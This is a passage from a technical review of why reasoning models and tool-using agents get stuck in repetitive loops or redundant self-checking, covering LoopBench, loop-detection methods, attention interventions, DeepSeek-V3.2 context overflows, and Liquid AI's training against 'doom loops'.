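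| Model size | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| 7B | 52% | 38% |
| 14B | 44% | 28% |

The rates fall as model size increases, and sampling lowers them but leaves them well above zero, as with textual loops. These rates cover only failed traces, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues don't explain how they identified a rejected step or a return to one, so it is hard to judge how reliable the counts are.

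Their theory helps to explain why such returns lengthen reasoning so much. They treat reasoning as a search through a tree, in which each attempt is a path of up to n steps and the model marks a step as wrong after each failure. Marking the first wrong step rules out everything that follows from it. If the model can mark that step often enough and doesn't go back to steps it has rejected, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with n. If it marks only steps in the second half of each attempt, its chance of choosing the right first step does not improve for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is 1,024 attempts for a 20-step solution.

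OpenThinker3-1.5B was in this position on the digits problem. Each time, it identified the contradiction and dropped the faulty argument, but its next attempt kept the requirement that had caused the contradiction.

Wolf and colleagues also cut traces from the 1.5B model about every 1,000 tokens and had the model continue to an answer 100 times from each cut. In traces that eventually succeeded, the share of correct answers generally rose as the trace went on. In failed traces, it stayed low and fluctuated. Within the successful traces, most self-corrections changed the share very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal. Those few large gains may be why training preserves self-correction.

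### Slow reasoning without a written trace

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of slow reasoning, drawn from physics. It studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly to an internal state until the answer stops changing. On hard puzzles, tiny changes to the starting state could greatly alter the solving time, and maps of that time showed fractal patterns. Slow runs lingered near answers that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route with a dead end. These near-solutions resemble the student's almost correct argument about the digits. Lai and colleagues conclude that slowdowns are an inevitable result of hard problems in modern AI models, but they tested only models that loop in this way, on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles, and none that reason by writing out a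 trace. Their statistical analysis also left out cases where more than 1% of runs hit the iteration limit, so it mainly describes reasoning that is slow but finishes.

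## LoopBench: repetition of ideas before repetition of words

Wolf and colleagues counted returns to rejected steps but did not explain how they recognized them. Duan and colleagues give a step-by-step method that uses a model's internal states to tell when differently worded sentences serve the same purpose. They found that a trace can start looping through the same ideas well before any text repeats. To collect enough loops to study, they built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause them, and published it in January 2026.

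### Seven tasks that provoke loops

GPT-5 wrote 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three are arithmetic to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division, and roots by Newton's method. The other four require a model to track many conditions at once: the Tower of Hanoi, finding a path through a grid with obstacles, working out which people in a group are lying, and working out what a group of logicians can deduce. Each prompt includes an instruction to write out every step.

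Duan and colleagues count two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a string of digits repeats back to back for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, a sentence or group of sentences recurs more than a set number of times. Both require repeated text, so the benchmark's loop rates exclude traces that only repeat ideas in different words.

Some of the sample problems are faulty. The 500-token threshold is based on the assumption that no problem needs more than 500 digits, but one asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros, and a model that writes each digit as a separate token would be classified as looping even though its answer is correct.

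A sample path problem has no solution. Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the path must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the goal. The sum goes from 0 to 36 in steps of 1, so it must pass through 3. In a sample puzzle about logicians, each one can see the other numbers in their row and knows that the row adds up to 50. They could all work out their own number immediately, but in the puzzle they fail to do so for 35 rounds.

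It is unclear how many of the 700 problems have such faults, but the benchmark partly measures how models respond to unanswerable questions. Such questions also made R1 write far more than usual.

### Which models loop

The table gives loop rates for some of the models, with the total for AIME 2025 in the last column. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild decoding penalty, and the closed models ran at their providers' default settings with reasoning switched on.

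| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total | Total on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% | 6.67% |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 16.86% | 24.57% | 41.43% | 10.00% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.81% | 13.43% | 41.24% | 3.33% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.29% | 5.77% | 30.06% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (base model) | 20.57% | 1.71% | 22.29% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (conventional) | 24.76% | 0.57% | 25.33% | 0% |
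| MiMo-V2-Flash (closed service) | 18.57% | 4.86% | 23.43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 5.00% | 0.29% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 4.43% | 0.29% | 4.71% | 0% |

Numerical loops are about as common in base and conventional models as in reasoning models, but statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. Statement loops appeared in 4% to 45% of outputs from the open reasoning models and in less than 3% of outputs from each base or conventional model. The difference is less clear at a temperature of 0.1, where a few base and conventional models reached 7% or 8%, about the same as QwQ-32B.

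The 2025 Gemini and Claude models did much better than the open ones, and nearly all their loops were numerical. Duan and colleagues write that most of the other closed models had numerical loop rates above 15%, but their results show this for only four of the eight configurations, two of which come from the same model.

On ordinary benchmarks, loops were rare at these settings. No model looped on more than three of the 30 AIME problems, or on more than 7.5% of 200 graduate-level questions sampled from the SuperGPQA benchmark. LoopBench is therefore good for comparing models under stress, but its rates are a poor guide to how often a user would encounter a loop.

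More random decoding usually reduced looping. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 92% of outputs at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0, though the settings also let it choose from more tokens at higher temperatures. Phi-4-reasoning was an exception, because its numerical loops rose from 20% to 28% to 39% as the temperature increased, even though its statement loops became rarer.

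### From repeated ideas to repeated words

Duan and colleagues track the ideas in a trace through hidden states, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token in its context. They average the final-layer hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence to get one point per sentence, then use the k-means algorithm to group the trace's sentences into 200 clusters of nearby points. This turns the trace into a sequence of clusters.

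Here is an invented extract from a number puzzle, with invented cluster numbers:

| Sentence | Cluster |
|---|---|
| Maybe I misread the rule about the corners. | 12 |
| If the top one is 7, this row comes to 48. | 31 |
| That isn't 50, so it fails. | 5 |
| Wait, let me look at the corner rule again. | 12 |
| Putting 11 there instead makes 52. | 31 |
| No good, we need exactly 50. | 5 |

The path 12, 31, 5, 12, 31, 5 is periodic, but no run of three words in the text occurs twice, so an n-gram detector would find no repetition.

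Duan and colleagues plot looping traces from Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. In these traces, the path settles into a cycle like this while the wording still varies, and verbatim repetition comes later. The clusters in the cycle consist mostly of doubts, retries and rejections. One cluster contains both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." The trace that Pipis and colleagues examined, about pairs of letters, went through the same two stages.

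*Topology of Reasoning* (2025) introduced the method to study normal reasoning. On primary-school word problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 covered more of the map than its base model, which suggests that it explored more broadly. A model stuck in a loop, by contrast, stops reaching new parts of the map.

But a periodic path does not prove that the model is repeating an idea. The clusters seem to group sentences partly by what they do, such as proposing or rejecting a case. The invented extract could come from a model sensibly trying 7, then 11, then 13, which would also trace a cycle. The evidence is also limited to a few traces from two models, and every trace ended in a verbatim loop. It shows that circling can come before verbatim repetition, but not how often a model circles and then recovers.

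### What sets off a loop

Duan and colleagues think a statement loop begins with an impasse, where the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. Two of the traces they print suggest a more specific explanation. In one, Qwen3-32B had to decide which of twelve people were telling the truth. It found the puzzle's only two consistent assignments, but assumed there could be only one, concluded that it must have made a mistake, and ended up repeating a passage that included "I'm at a loss. Both scenarios are valid."

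In the other, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 had to move 18 Tower of Hanoi disks, with the number of moves for each disk set by the Fibonacci sequence. Those numbers add up to 6,764, but moving 18 disks takes at least 262,143 moves. The model's output suggested that the problem was impossible, then that the model might be "missing a key insight", and then repeated this reasoning word for word. Both models reached the right conclusion but doubted it because the question implied something else.

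Just before repetition starts, such traces contain many words like "But", "Wait" and "Maybe". These tend to occur where the model is uncertain how to continue. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the next token:

> H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token is certain.

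Duan and colleagues compared 50 traces that looped with 50 that didn't. In the looping traces, these words were densest and received the largest share of attention in the window just before repetition. The researchers conclude that attention to these words drives the model into the loop.

The comparison doesn't establish this. A problem the model can't solve would produce more second thoughts and more loops, even if neither caused the other. Words that appear more often also receive more attention in total, even if the attention to each occurrence doesn't increase. The same caution applies to *Know When to Stop* (2026), which reports that "alternatively" is over four times as common in incorrect traces from Nemotron models.

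The idea of an impasse has some independent support. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes previous work that interprets repetition as a fallback, in which a model copies earlier text when it can't identify a plausible continuation.

Numerical loops seem to start differently. A long calculation can produce a run of zeros or a recurring block of digits, which soon makes up most of the recent text. The model then continues the pattern. It doesn't have to re-examine its earlier reasoning to do this, which would explain why base models do it too.

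### What keeps a loop going

Once verbatim repetition starts, entropy falls almost to zero. Duan and colleagues also found that the hidden states of the same word in successive rounds of a loop became nearly identical. This describes being stuck well but does little to explain it, since we would expect the same word after the same long passage to have a similar hidden state.

Their explanation is how models distribute attention. Attention is high on the first few tokens of the text, low in the middle, and high again on the most recent tokens, so a plot of attention by position is V-shaped. This is ordinarily harmless, but in a loop the recent tokens are all copies of earlier text, so the model attends mainly to copies and becomes more confident in producing another. The V shape also appears in normal reasoning, so it could help sustain a loop but can't by itself explain why one starts.

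*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured the barrier to leaving a loop in GPT-2 and other small models. This barrier depends on how far the repeated token's score exceeds those of competing tokens. It grew between the second and sixth rounds in 135 of 139 loops, then levelled off in most cases.

### Tests that intervene

The best way to test whether attention matters is to change it. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from a model's attention when a trace was heading for excessive reflection or a loop. When the classifier predicted either, they rescaled the attention weights towards the pattern of normal traces, adjusting both the share given to the prompt and the balance among the tokens already generated.

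Averaged over five models, the loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. It fell by 16 points in both models distilled from R1, but by only 2.4 points in the newer Qwen3.6-27B. Average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, so the change did not reduce looping simply by damaging the models.

This is evidence that attention contributes to loops, but it leaves most of them unexplained. Nearly all the loops came from prompts designed to trap the model, such as one that asks why a correct answer is wrong, and from questions with a missing premise. The result doesn't show that these particular attention patterns are the cause, because almost any disturbance might also free some models from a loop.

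*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports another intervention, which changes a single neuron. In one test of a 31-billion-parameter model, also with a decoding penalty, this raised the number of outputs that ended naturally from one in eight to four in eight. The other four were still in what the paper calls soft loops, as opposed to tight ones. Eight outputs are only weak evidence, but the result would fit the pattern of remedies working better on textual loops than on semantic ones.

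*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervenes on the text instead. Its method predicts where a trace became trapped, deletes everything from that point and starts again, using a higher temperature in severe cases. This improved results on several benchmarks, including AIME. This suggests that the text a model has already written helps keep it stuck, although a fresh attempt can also succeed by luck.

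### Predicting a loop

If circling comes before verbatim repetition, a program could raise an alarm in between. Duan and colleagues first train a linear classifier to distinguish the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text, which it does with an accuracy of 98% or more for statement loops. Recognizing a loop that has already started is easy, however, and a repeated string would reveal it anyway. To predict one, they apply the classifier to each new sentence and add up its scores with CUSUM, a statistical method for detecting when a process has changed:

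> Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here xᵢ is the classifier's score for sentence i, with higher scores for sentences that more closely resemble looping text, and r is the average score in traces that don't loop. The running total S starts at zero. The alarm sounds when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

Suppose r is −1, h is 5 and p is 3:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
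|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x − r | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total S | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

The high score at sentence 2 has little effect because sentence 3 mostly cancels it. The scores stay above average from sentence 4 onward, S passes 5 at sentence 6, and the alarm sounds at sentence 8. If p were 1, the alarm would sound at sentence 6.

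Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight models, with equal numbers of looping and normal traces. It caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the repetition began, on average 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) ahead. It raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal traces, a rate the researchers describe as low. With p set to 1, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

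These false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, because most traces don't loop. Suppose 50 traces in 1,000 do. At the rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector would catch 37 of the 50 and raise 228 false alarms on the other 950, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary questions, which give a model less reason to re-examine its reasoning than LoopBench does.

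The false alarm rate is also surprisingly high given how the researchers set the threshold, h. They calibrated on 50 normal traces and set h at least 20% above the highest total that S reached in those traces. If the normal traces in the test were similar, each would have only about a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding even the calibration maximum. Either the test traces were different from the calibration traces, or the procedure was different from its description.

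Some of the false alarms may be traces in which the model did repeat its ideas but then recovered. If so, the detector correctly identified the repetition but wrongly predicted what would follow, and semantic repetition would be a warning sign from which models often recover.

Zhang and colleagues' classifier gives even earlier warnings. On questions with a missing premise, its estimated probability of trouble reached 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began after about 4,450. But the classifier may be responding partly to the type of prompt. With one kind of trap prompt, it labelled every trace from GLM-4.7-Flash as excessive reflection, although none ended in a loop.

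Duan and colleagues inserted the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer" into looping traces. When they inserted it after sentences had begun to repeat, an average of 71% of traces across the eight models ended within 4,000 tokens, the longest limit they tried. When they inserted it at the early alarm, 76% did. So the loops are easier to escape than the researchers' account of attention suggests, and the early alarm helps only a little. The researchers measured whether the model finished its reasoning, but not whether its answer was correct.

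### Whether larger models loop less

Duan and colleagues found no clear link between looping and model size, but Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family looped less. Counting the two kinds of loop separately removes much of this disagreement. The table gives looping rates on LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6.

| Family and kind of loop | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from R1, statement loops | 44.86% | 37.14% | 36.00% |
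| Qwen distilled from R1, numerical loops | 17.14% | 19.14% | 14.00% |
| Qwen3, statement loops | 10.43% | 5.43% | 4.29% |
| Qwen3, numerical loops | 18.86% | 21.99% | 26.43% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families, but in Qwen3 numerical loops become more common, which cancels the improvement in the total. At the other two temperatures, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also has fewer statement loops and more numerical loops than the smallest one. Perhaps larger models more often attempt the full calculation instead of stopping early, but nobody has tested this. Competition problems rarely require hundreds of digits, so the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted on AIME were probably more like statement loops.

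Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for a model of any size, some problems may be hard enough to make it loop. Fewer competition problems are hard for a larger model, but it still can't find a path that doesn't exist. A benchmark with impossible problems would therefore show less benefit from size.

The two studies also used different decoding settings. Pipis and colleagues saw the largest differences at temperature zero with no decoding penalty. Duan and colleagues always used a decoding penalty and a temperature of at least 0.1. Loops were rare on AIME 2025 at those settings, and each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so Duan and colleagues could hardly have detected an effect of model size there.

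Two other studies found no advantage for larger models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* found that greedy decoding led to loops on 33 to 37 of 40 prompts at every model size, and that the barrier to escape was higher in the larger models. Of the four models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, the two prone to endless loops had 26 and 31 billion parameters, but the evidence comes from only three prompts, which were already known to cause trouble. Larger models might enter loops less often but have more difficulty escaping them.

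Training seems to matter more than size. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 looped in only 15% of outputs, compared with 29% for Qwen3-8B itself and 41% for the Llama model of the same size distilled from the original R1. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation doesn't matter either. But the four models distilled from the original R1 had the highest rates of statement loops among the models tested, which also suggests that the choice of training traces matters.

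## DeepSeek-V3.2: tool-using agents that run past the context limit

LoopBench uses problems written to provoke loops, but redundant checking also causes trouble in more ordinary work. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, can act as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling software tools such as a search engine or a web browser. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), acknowledges that the model "frequently engages in redundant self-verification" in such tasks. This makes its runs very long and often pushes them past its context window of about 128,000 tokens.

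The developers noticed the problem particularly on the GitHub and Playwright tasks of MCP-Mark, a benchmark of tool use. GitHub hosts code, and Playwright controls a web browser. V3.2 scored 38.0 on MCP-Mark overall, well ahead of two other open models but behind GPT-5 at 50.9. The developers say the overflows lowered V3.2's score, but they don't report how often the overflows happened or how many points were lost. Reasoning still improved the overall score, since the same model scored only 26.5 without it.

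### How an agent fills its context

In each round, an agent reasons, calls a tool and receives the result, and all three normally stay in the context for the next round. Suppose the instructions take up 8,000 tokens, and each round adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning, 100 for the tool call and 2,400 for the result. A window of 128,000 tokens then has room for 30 rounds. If the model spends a second round checking every action, it has room for only 15 actions, and a task that needs 20 will fail even if every action was right. Redundant checks use more context in an agent than in a model working without tools, because each check can also bring in another copy of a web page or file.

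Long searches fill the context window too. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how its small search agent answered one that gave six facts about an unnamed author. The agent made 35 searches, visited 47 pages and ruled out more than 20 candidates. It then searched for the oddest fact, a recurring nightmare about a wolf, and found an interview in which the author described it. The run was long mainly because the agent had so many candidates to rule out.

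In DeepSeek's search tests, roughly 20% or more of cases exceeded V3.2's context window. The developers don't separate long searches from redundant checking, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model overthinks.

### Which reasoning V3.2 keeps

DeepSeek-R1 discarded its earlier reasoning when the next message arrived. That works in a conversation, but each tool result is also a new message, so an agent would have to reason through the whole problem again after every call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning while only tool results arrive and discards it when the user sends a new message. The tool calls and their results stay in the context either way.

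Keeping the reasoning avoids one kind of repeated work but fills the window faster. In the example above, discarding it after each round would make room for 48 rounds instead of 30, but the model would have to use some of that space to work out again what it had already decided.

Some agent programs, including Roo Code and Terminus, send tool results as user messages. This makes V3.2 lose its reasoning after every call, and DeepSeek recommends switching reasoning off in these programs. On MCP-Mark, however, the developers labelled tool results as such, so V3.2's earlier reasoning should have stayed in its context. Lost reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain why V3.2 repeated its checks there.

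DeepSeek did not test other explanations. The outcome reward used in V3.2's training can reinforce needless checks, though the length penalty should have discouraged them. The reinforcement learning also did not include the tools in MCP-Mark, and a model may have more reason to check its actions when the tools are unfamiliar.

### Clearing the context

*DeepSeek-V3.2* compares three ways to make room when a search agent has used 80% of its window:

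- Summary has the model summarize the run so far and start again from the summary.
- Discard-75% deletes the first three quarters of the tool-call history.
- Discard-all deletes the entire tool-call history.

Without any of these methods, V3.2 scored 51.4 on BrowseComp. Summary raised the score to as much as 60.2, but runs averaged 364 steps. Discard-all, the crudest method, scored highest at 67.6.

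The gain from Discard-all is larger than the overflow figure would suggest. If 20% of BrowseComp cases had overflowed and all of those had failed, Discard-all would have had to solve about 80% of them to add 16.2 points, while V3.2 would have solved only 64% of the cases that fit. So probably either well over 20% of BrowseComp cases overflowed, or the resets also helped some runs that would have finished without one.

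The developers also tried running several independent attempts and choosing the one with the fewest steps. This scored about as well as Discard-all but needed many more steps in total. Some of the benefit of a reset may come from starting over rather than from clearing the context. The developers also expect context management to help with redundant checking, but they give figures only for BrowseComp, so it is unclear how much it would help on the GitHub and Playwright tasks.

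Qu and colleagues used a method similar to Summary. When the context reaches 64,000 tokens, their method compresses each earlier tool interaction into one sentence. With it, their agent's score on a sample of 400 BrowseComp questions rose from 20.3% to 27.5%, even though the run without it had a context window twice as large.

A larger context window postpones the problem. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it made a million-token window standard across its services. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the V4 models keep all their reasoning during tool use, even after the user sends another message. On BrowseComp, the developers gave V4 up to 512,000 tokens, four times V3.2's window, and still used Discard-all. The larger V4 model scored 83.4 at its highest effort level. The benchmark results don't include rates of overflow or redundant checking, so we can't tell from them whether V4 checks its work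 less than V3.2 did.

### When longer reasoning pays

DeepSeek also built an experimental version of V3.2, called Speciale, with a weaker length penalty. The table compares accuracy and average output length for V3.2, Speciale and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The first three benchmarks cover mathematics, GPQA Diamond covers science, and Humanity's Last Exam covers many expert subjects.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
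|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 tokens | 96.0%, 23,000 tokens | 95.0%, 15,000 tokens |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19,000 tokens | 99.2%, 27,000 tokens | 97.5%, 16,000 tokens |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27,000 tokens | 84.5%, 45,000 tokens | 83.3%, 18,000 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7,000 tokens | 85.7%, 16,000 tokens | 91.9%, 8,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, 21,000 tokens | 30.6%, 35,000 tokens | 37.7%, 15,000 tokens |

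Speciale used about 40% to 130% more tokens than V3.2 and scored 3 to 7 points higher. Penalizing length heavily enough to remove all redundant checking might therefore also reduce accuracy. But Gemini did about as well as Speciale on the mathematics and better on the other two benchmarks with 40% to 65% as many tokens, so high accuracy doesn't require such long traces.

The comparison between the two versions does not isolate the effect of length, because DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning problems and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. These differences in training may account for some of the gain.

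The V4 models offer a similar comparison, because their highest effort level, Max, also comes from training with a weaker length penalty. Its prompt includes an instruction to write out every step and rejected hypothesis, so that "absolutely no assumption is left unchecked". On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the larger model scored 38.3 at Max and 27.4 at the level below. On MCPAtlas, a tool-use benchmark, its scores were almost the same, 73.6 at Max and 74.2 at the level below, although Max did improve its scores on some other tool benchmarks.

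DeepSeek has favored longer attempts in one setting and shorter ones in another. For the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, the developers generated 500 programs per problem with Speciale and removed those that failed the sample tests, were too long or came with an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem. They then submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning traces and scored high enough for a gold medal. On BrowseComp, they chose the attempt with the fewest steps. They don't report testing either rule against its opposite.

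### Unlearning repeated searches

LiteResearcher shows that reinforcement learning can reduce repetition in an agent without a penalty on length or repetition. Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on 68,231 runs by a larger search agent, after removing any run that repeated the same tool call more than three times. The fine-tuned model still often issued the same search or reopened the same page repeatedly, which was one of the main reasons for its wrong answers. Like the OpenThinker3 models, it looped much more than one would expect from its training examples.

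Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 if another model judged the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows approximate averages at the start of this training and after 420 steps.

| | Start | After 420 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Response length | 18,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
| Rounds per run | 30 | 24 |
| Share of runs truncated | 0.28 | 0.02 |

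Part of the fall in truncation may be due to a higher token limit, which the researchers raised from 32,000 to 48,000 after step 220. This would have reduced truncation even if the agent had behaved as before. They also raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which often reduces looping, and changed the mix of questions. But run length and the number of tool calls had already dropped sharply before step 220, so the higher limit can't explain the whole improvement. In the second stage both rose again, along with accuracy, which Qu and colleagues interpret as more productive searching. They attribute the drop in truncation to fewer repeated actions but don't report how often the agent repeated an action before and after training.

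This is compatible with the growth of redundant checking in Qwen3-4B, because an outcome reward discourages repetition only when it keeps the model from a correct answer. Repeated searches were also easy to recognize as useless here, because the agent trained on a stored copy of part of the web, where the same search should return the same pages. Rechecking an argument, by contrast, might expose a mistake.

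### Deleting redundant steps

Discard-all deletes useful and useless material alike. In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose what to delete. Their method adds a small set of weights to a reasoning model and switches them on after every 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The model then reads its context and marks each redundant passage by giving its first and last few words. A program deletes these passages, the added weights switch off, and the model continues reasoning from the shortened text.

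To create training examples, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose deletions in 1,000 mathematical traces. The reasoning model then continued eight times from the original text and eight times from the shortened text, and the researchers kept a deletion only if it did not reduce accuracy. Of about 8,000 candidates, 6,648 passed. This test doesn't depend on matching words, so the method can learn to remove reworded arguments as well as verbatim repeats. In one example, it deleted a passage in which the model rechecked a case it had already ruled out, and the model then tried a different approach.

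The table gives average accuracy and response length over six sets of difficult problems, most of them mathematical.

| Model | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.24%, 17,500 tokens | 48.14%, 13,800 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.47%, 18,100 tokens | 62.30%, 15,900 tokens |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.18%, 26,100 tokens | 70.47%, 19,300 tokens |

The deletion weights trained on Qwen3-8B also worked on the output of V3.2-Speciale. On IMOAnswerBench, they raised its accuracy from 83.54% to 85.87% while cutting tokens by 46%. This suggests that much of Speciale's extra text was unnecessary once the model had moved on, even if writing it had been useful. The researchers ran each problem only once, so the accuracy gain may be partly due to chance.

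Although the method shortened the context, each problem took 56% longer on the largest Qwen3 model, because the model had to write the deletion commands and process the altered text again. Memory use for the stored context fell by 45%.

Deleting context carelessly can cause repetition instead of preventing it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what to delete without being trained for the task, it sometimes removed steps that the model still needed, and the model wrote them out again. Two older methods, which delete tokens based on how much attention they receive, made Qwen3-8B less accurate on average and more likely to get stuck in loops. An agent that clears its tool history could likewise repeat searches that are no longer in its context, though DeepSeek doesn't say whether V3.2 did this.

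Zheng and colleagues report that deletion raised accuracy on questions where the largest Qwen3 model had originally written more than 80,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from zero to about 50% according to the paper's abstract, but to 28% according to its conclusion. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the questions by how badly the original run had gone, so running the model again without deletion might also have solved some of them. They did not test the method on agents that use tools.

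Their data also give a rough idea of how often a trace that fills the context is stuck in a loop. Qwen3-8B wrote 480 traces on AIME problems. Of these, 31 reached the context limit, and 26 of those were stuck repeating themselves. The other five might have finished with more space.

### Reports from deployed products

Users of commercial models have reported similar failures, though these reports are hard to verify. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes giving the model a programming problem about reversing the middle bits of a number. The model kept checking its solution on one integer after another. It found the solution correct for 67,108,863, 67,108,864 and 134,217,727, then went on to 134,217,728. Each of these numbers is a power of two or one less, where such a program might well fail. Each check was therefore reasonable in itself, but there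 is always another power of two to check. The model continued until it reached the user's output cap of about 16,000 tokens, and the service returned part of the unfinished reasoning as if it were the answer.

This is a single incident, and a forum responder who tried to reproduce it could not. The user estimated that 3% to 5% of requests failed this way, based only on their own tests with the temperature set to zero. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning, but it gives no rate. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature setting, so the advice no longer applies to them.

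Another forum post, *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, from April 2026, describes something closer to a semantic loop. The user had asked for data in JSON, a strict text format. In dozens of the reasoning summaries that Google's service shows, the model checked the same formatting rules, mostly in different words. It declared the output flawless several times but kept checking until it had nearly reached the output limit. The summaries also mention conflicting instructions, so the task may have been impossible, like some LoopBench problems. The user estimated that about 30% of requests failed, but other users' prompts may have been very different.

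Neither Google nor DeepSeek appears to have published how often its current models loop in normal use. A single loop can now run much longer than before. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, written for people who run the model themselves, recommends allowing up to 384,000 output tokens at the two highest effort levels of the August 2026 version. A trace that looped until that limit would be three times as long as V3.2's context window.

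## LFM2.5: training a small model out of loops

Liquid AI, which develops much smaller models, has published how often one of them looped after each stage of training. Its January 2026 release post, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, describes a reasoning model with 1.2 billion parameters that fits in 900 megabytes of memory on a phone. In July the company released Antidoom, a method that finds the tokens where a model's loops begin and trains the model only at those positions. Both efforts greatly reduced textual loops, but there is much less evidence about semantic ones.

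### Loop rates during training

Liquid AI uses "doom looping" to mean getting stuck in repetitive text instead of reaching a conclusion. The table shows how often this happened on a set of representative prompts after each stage.

| Stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on more traces afterward barely changed the loop rate. Both stages train the model to imitate text, so it had no examples of loops to avoid.

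Preference training supplied those examples. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote six responses, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and another language model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen example. The rejected example was a looping response if there was one, whatever its score, and otherwise the lowest-scoring response. Training then made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

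If each response had an independent 15% chance of looping, about 62% of prompts would produce at least one looping response to reject. The real share was probably lower, because loops tend to cluster on hard problems.

During reinforcement learning, Liquid AI penalized repeated n-grams, but only early in training. The penalty therefore had less time to discourage legitimate checks, the problem that made a similar filter harmful in rStar2-Agent.

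The figures show when looping fell but not why. Preference training taught the model to prefer highly rated responses as well as to avoid loops, and such responses seldom loop anyway. The reinforcement learning stage combined the n-gram penalty with rewards for correct answers. The developers also repeatedly merged models trained for different skills, and the final model's lineage includes 25 checkpoints. They masked overlong rollouts too. If the masking covered loops that ran to the length limit, neither the penalty nor the outcome reward would have acted on those loops directly. Separating these effects would require training runs that each leave out one component.

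The finished model scored 87.96% on MATH-500, compared with 81.92% for the larger Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, and it used fewer tokens. So a small model can have a very low loop rate and still be good at mathematical reasoning. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the score came from removing loops.

### How Antidoom works

By May 2026 Liquid AI had moved from rejecting whole responses to targeting individual tokens. Its *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* describes a training stage for a larger model that identifies tokens likely to start a loop in a particular context and shifts probability to plausible alternatives. Its *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, explains the full method, called Antidoom.

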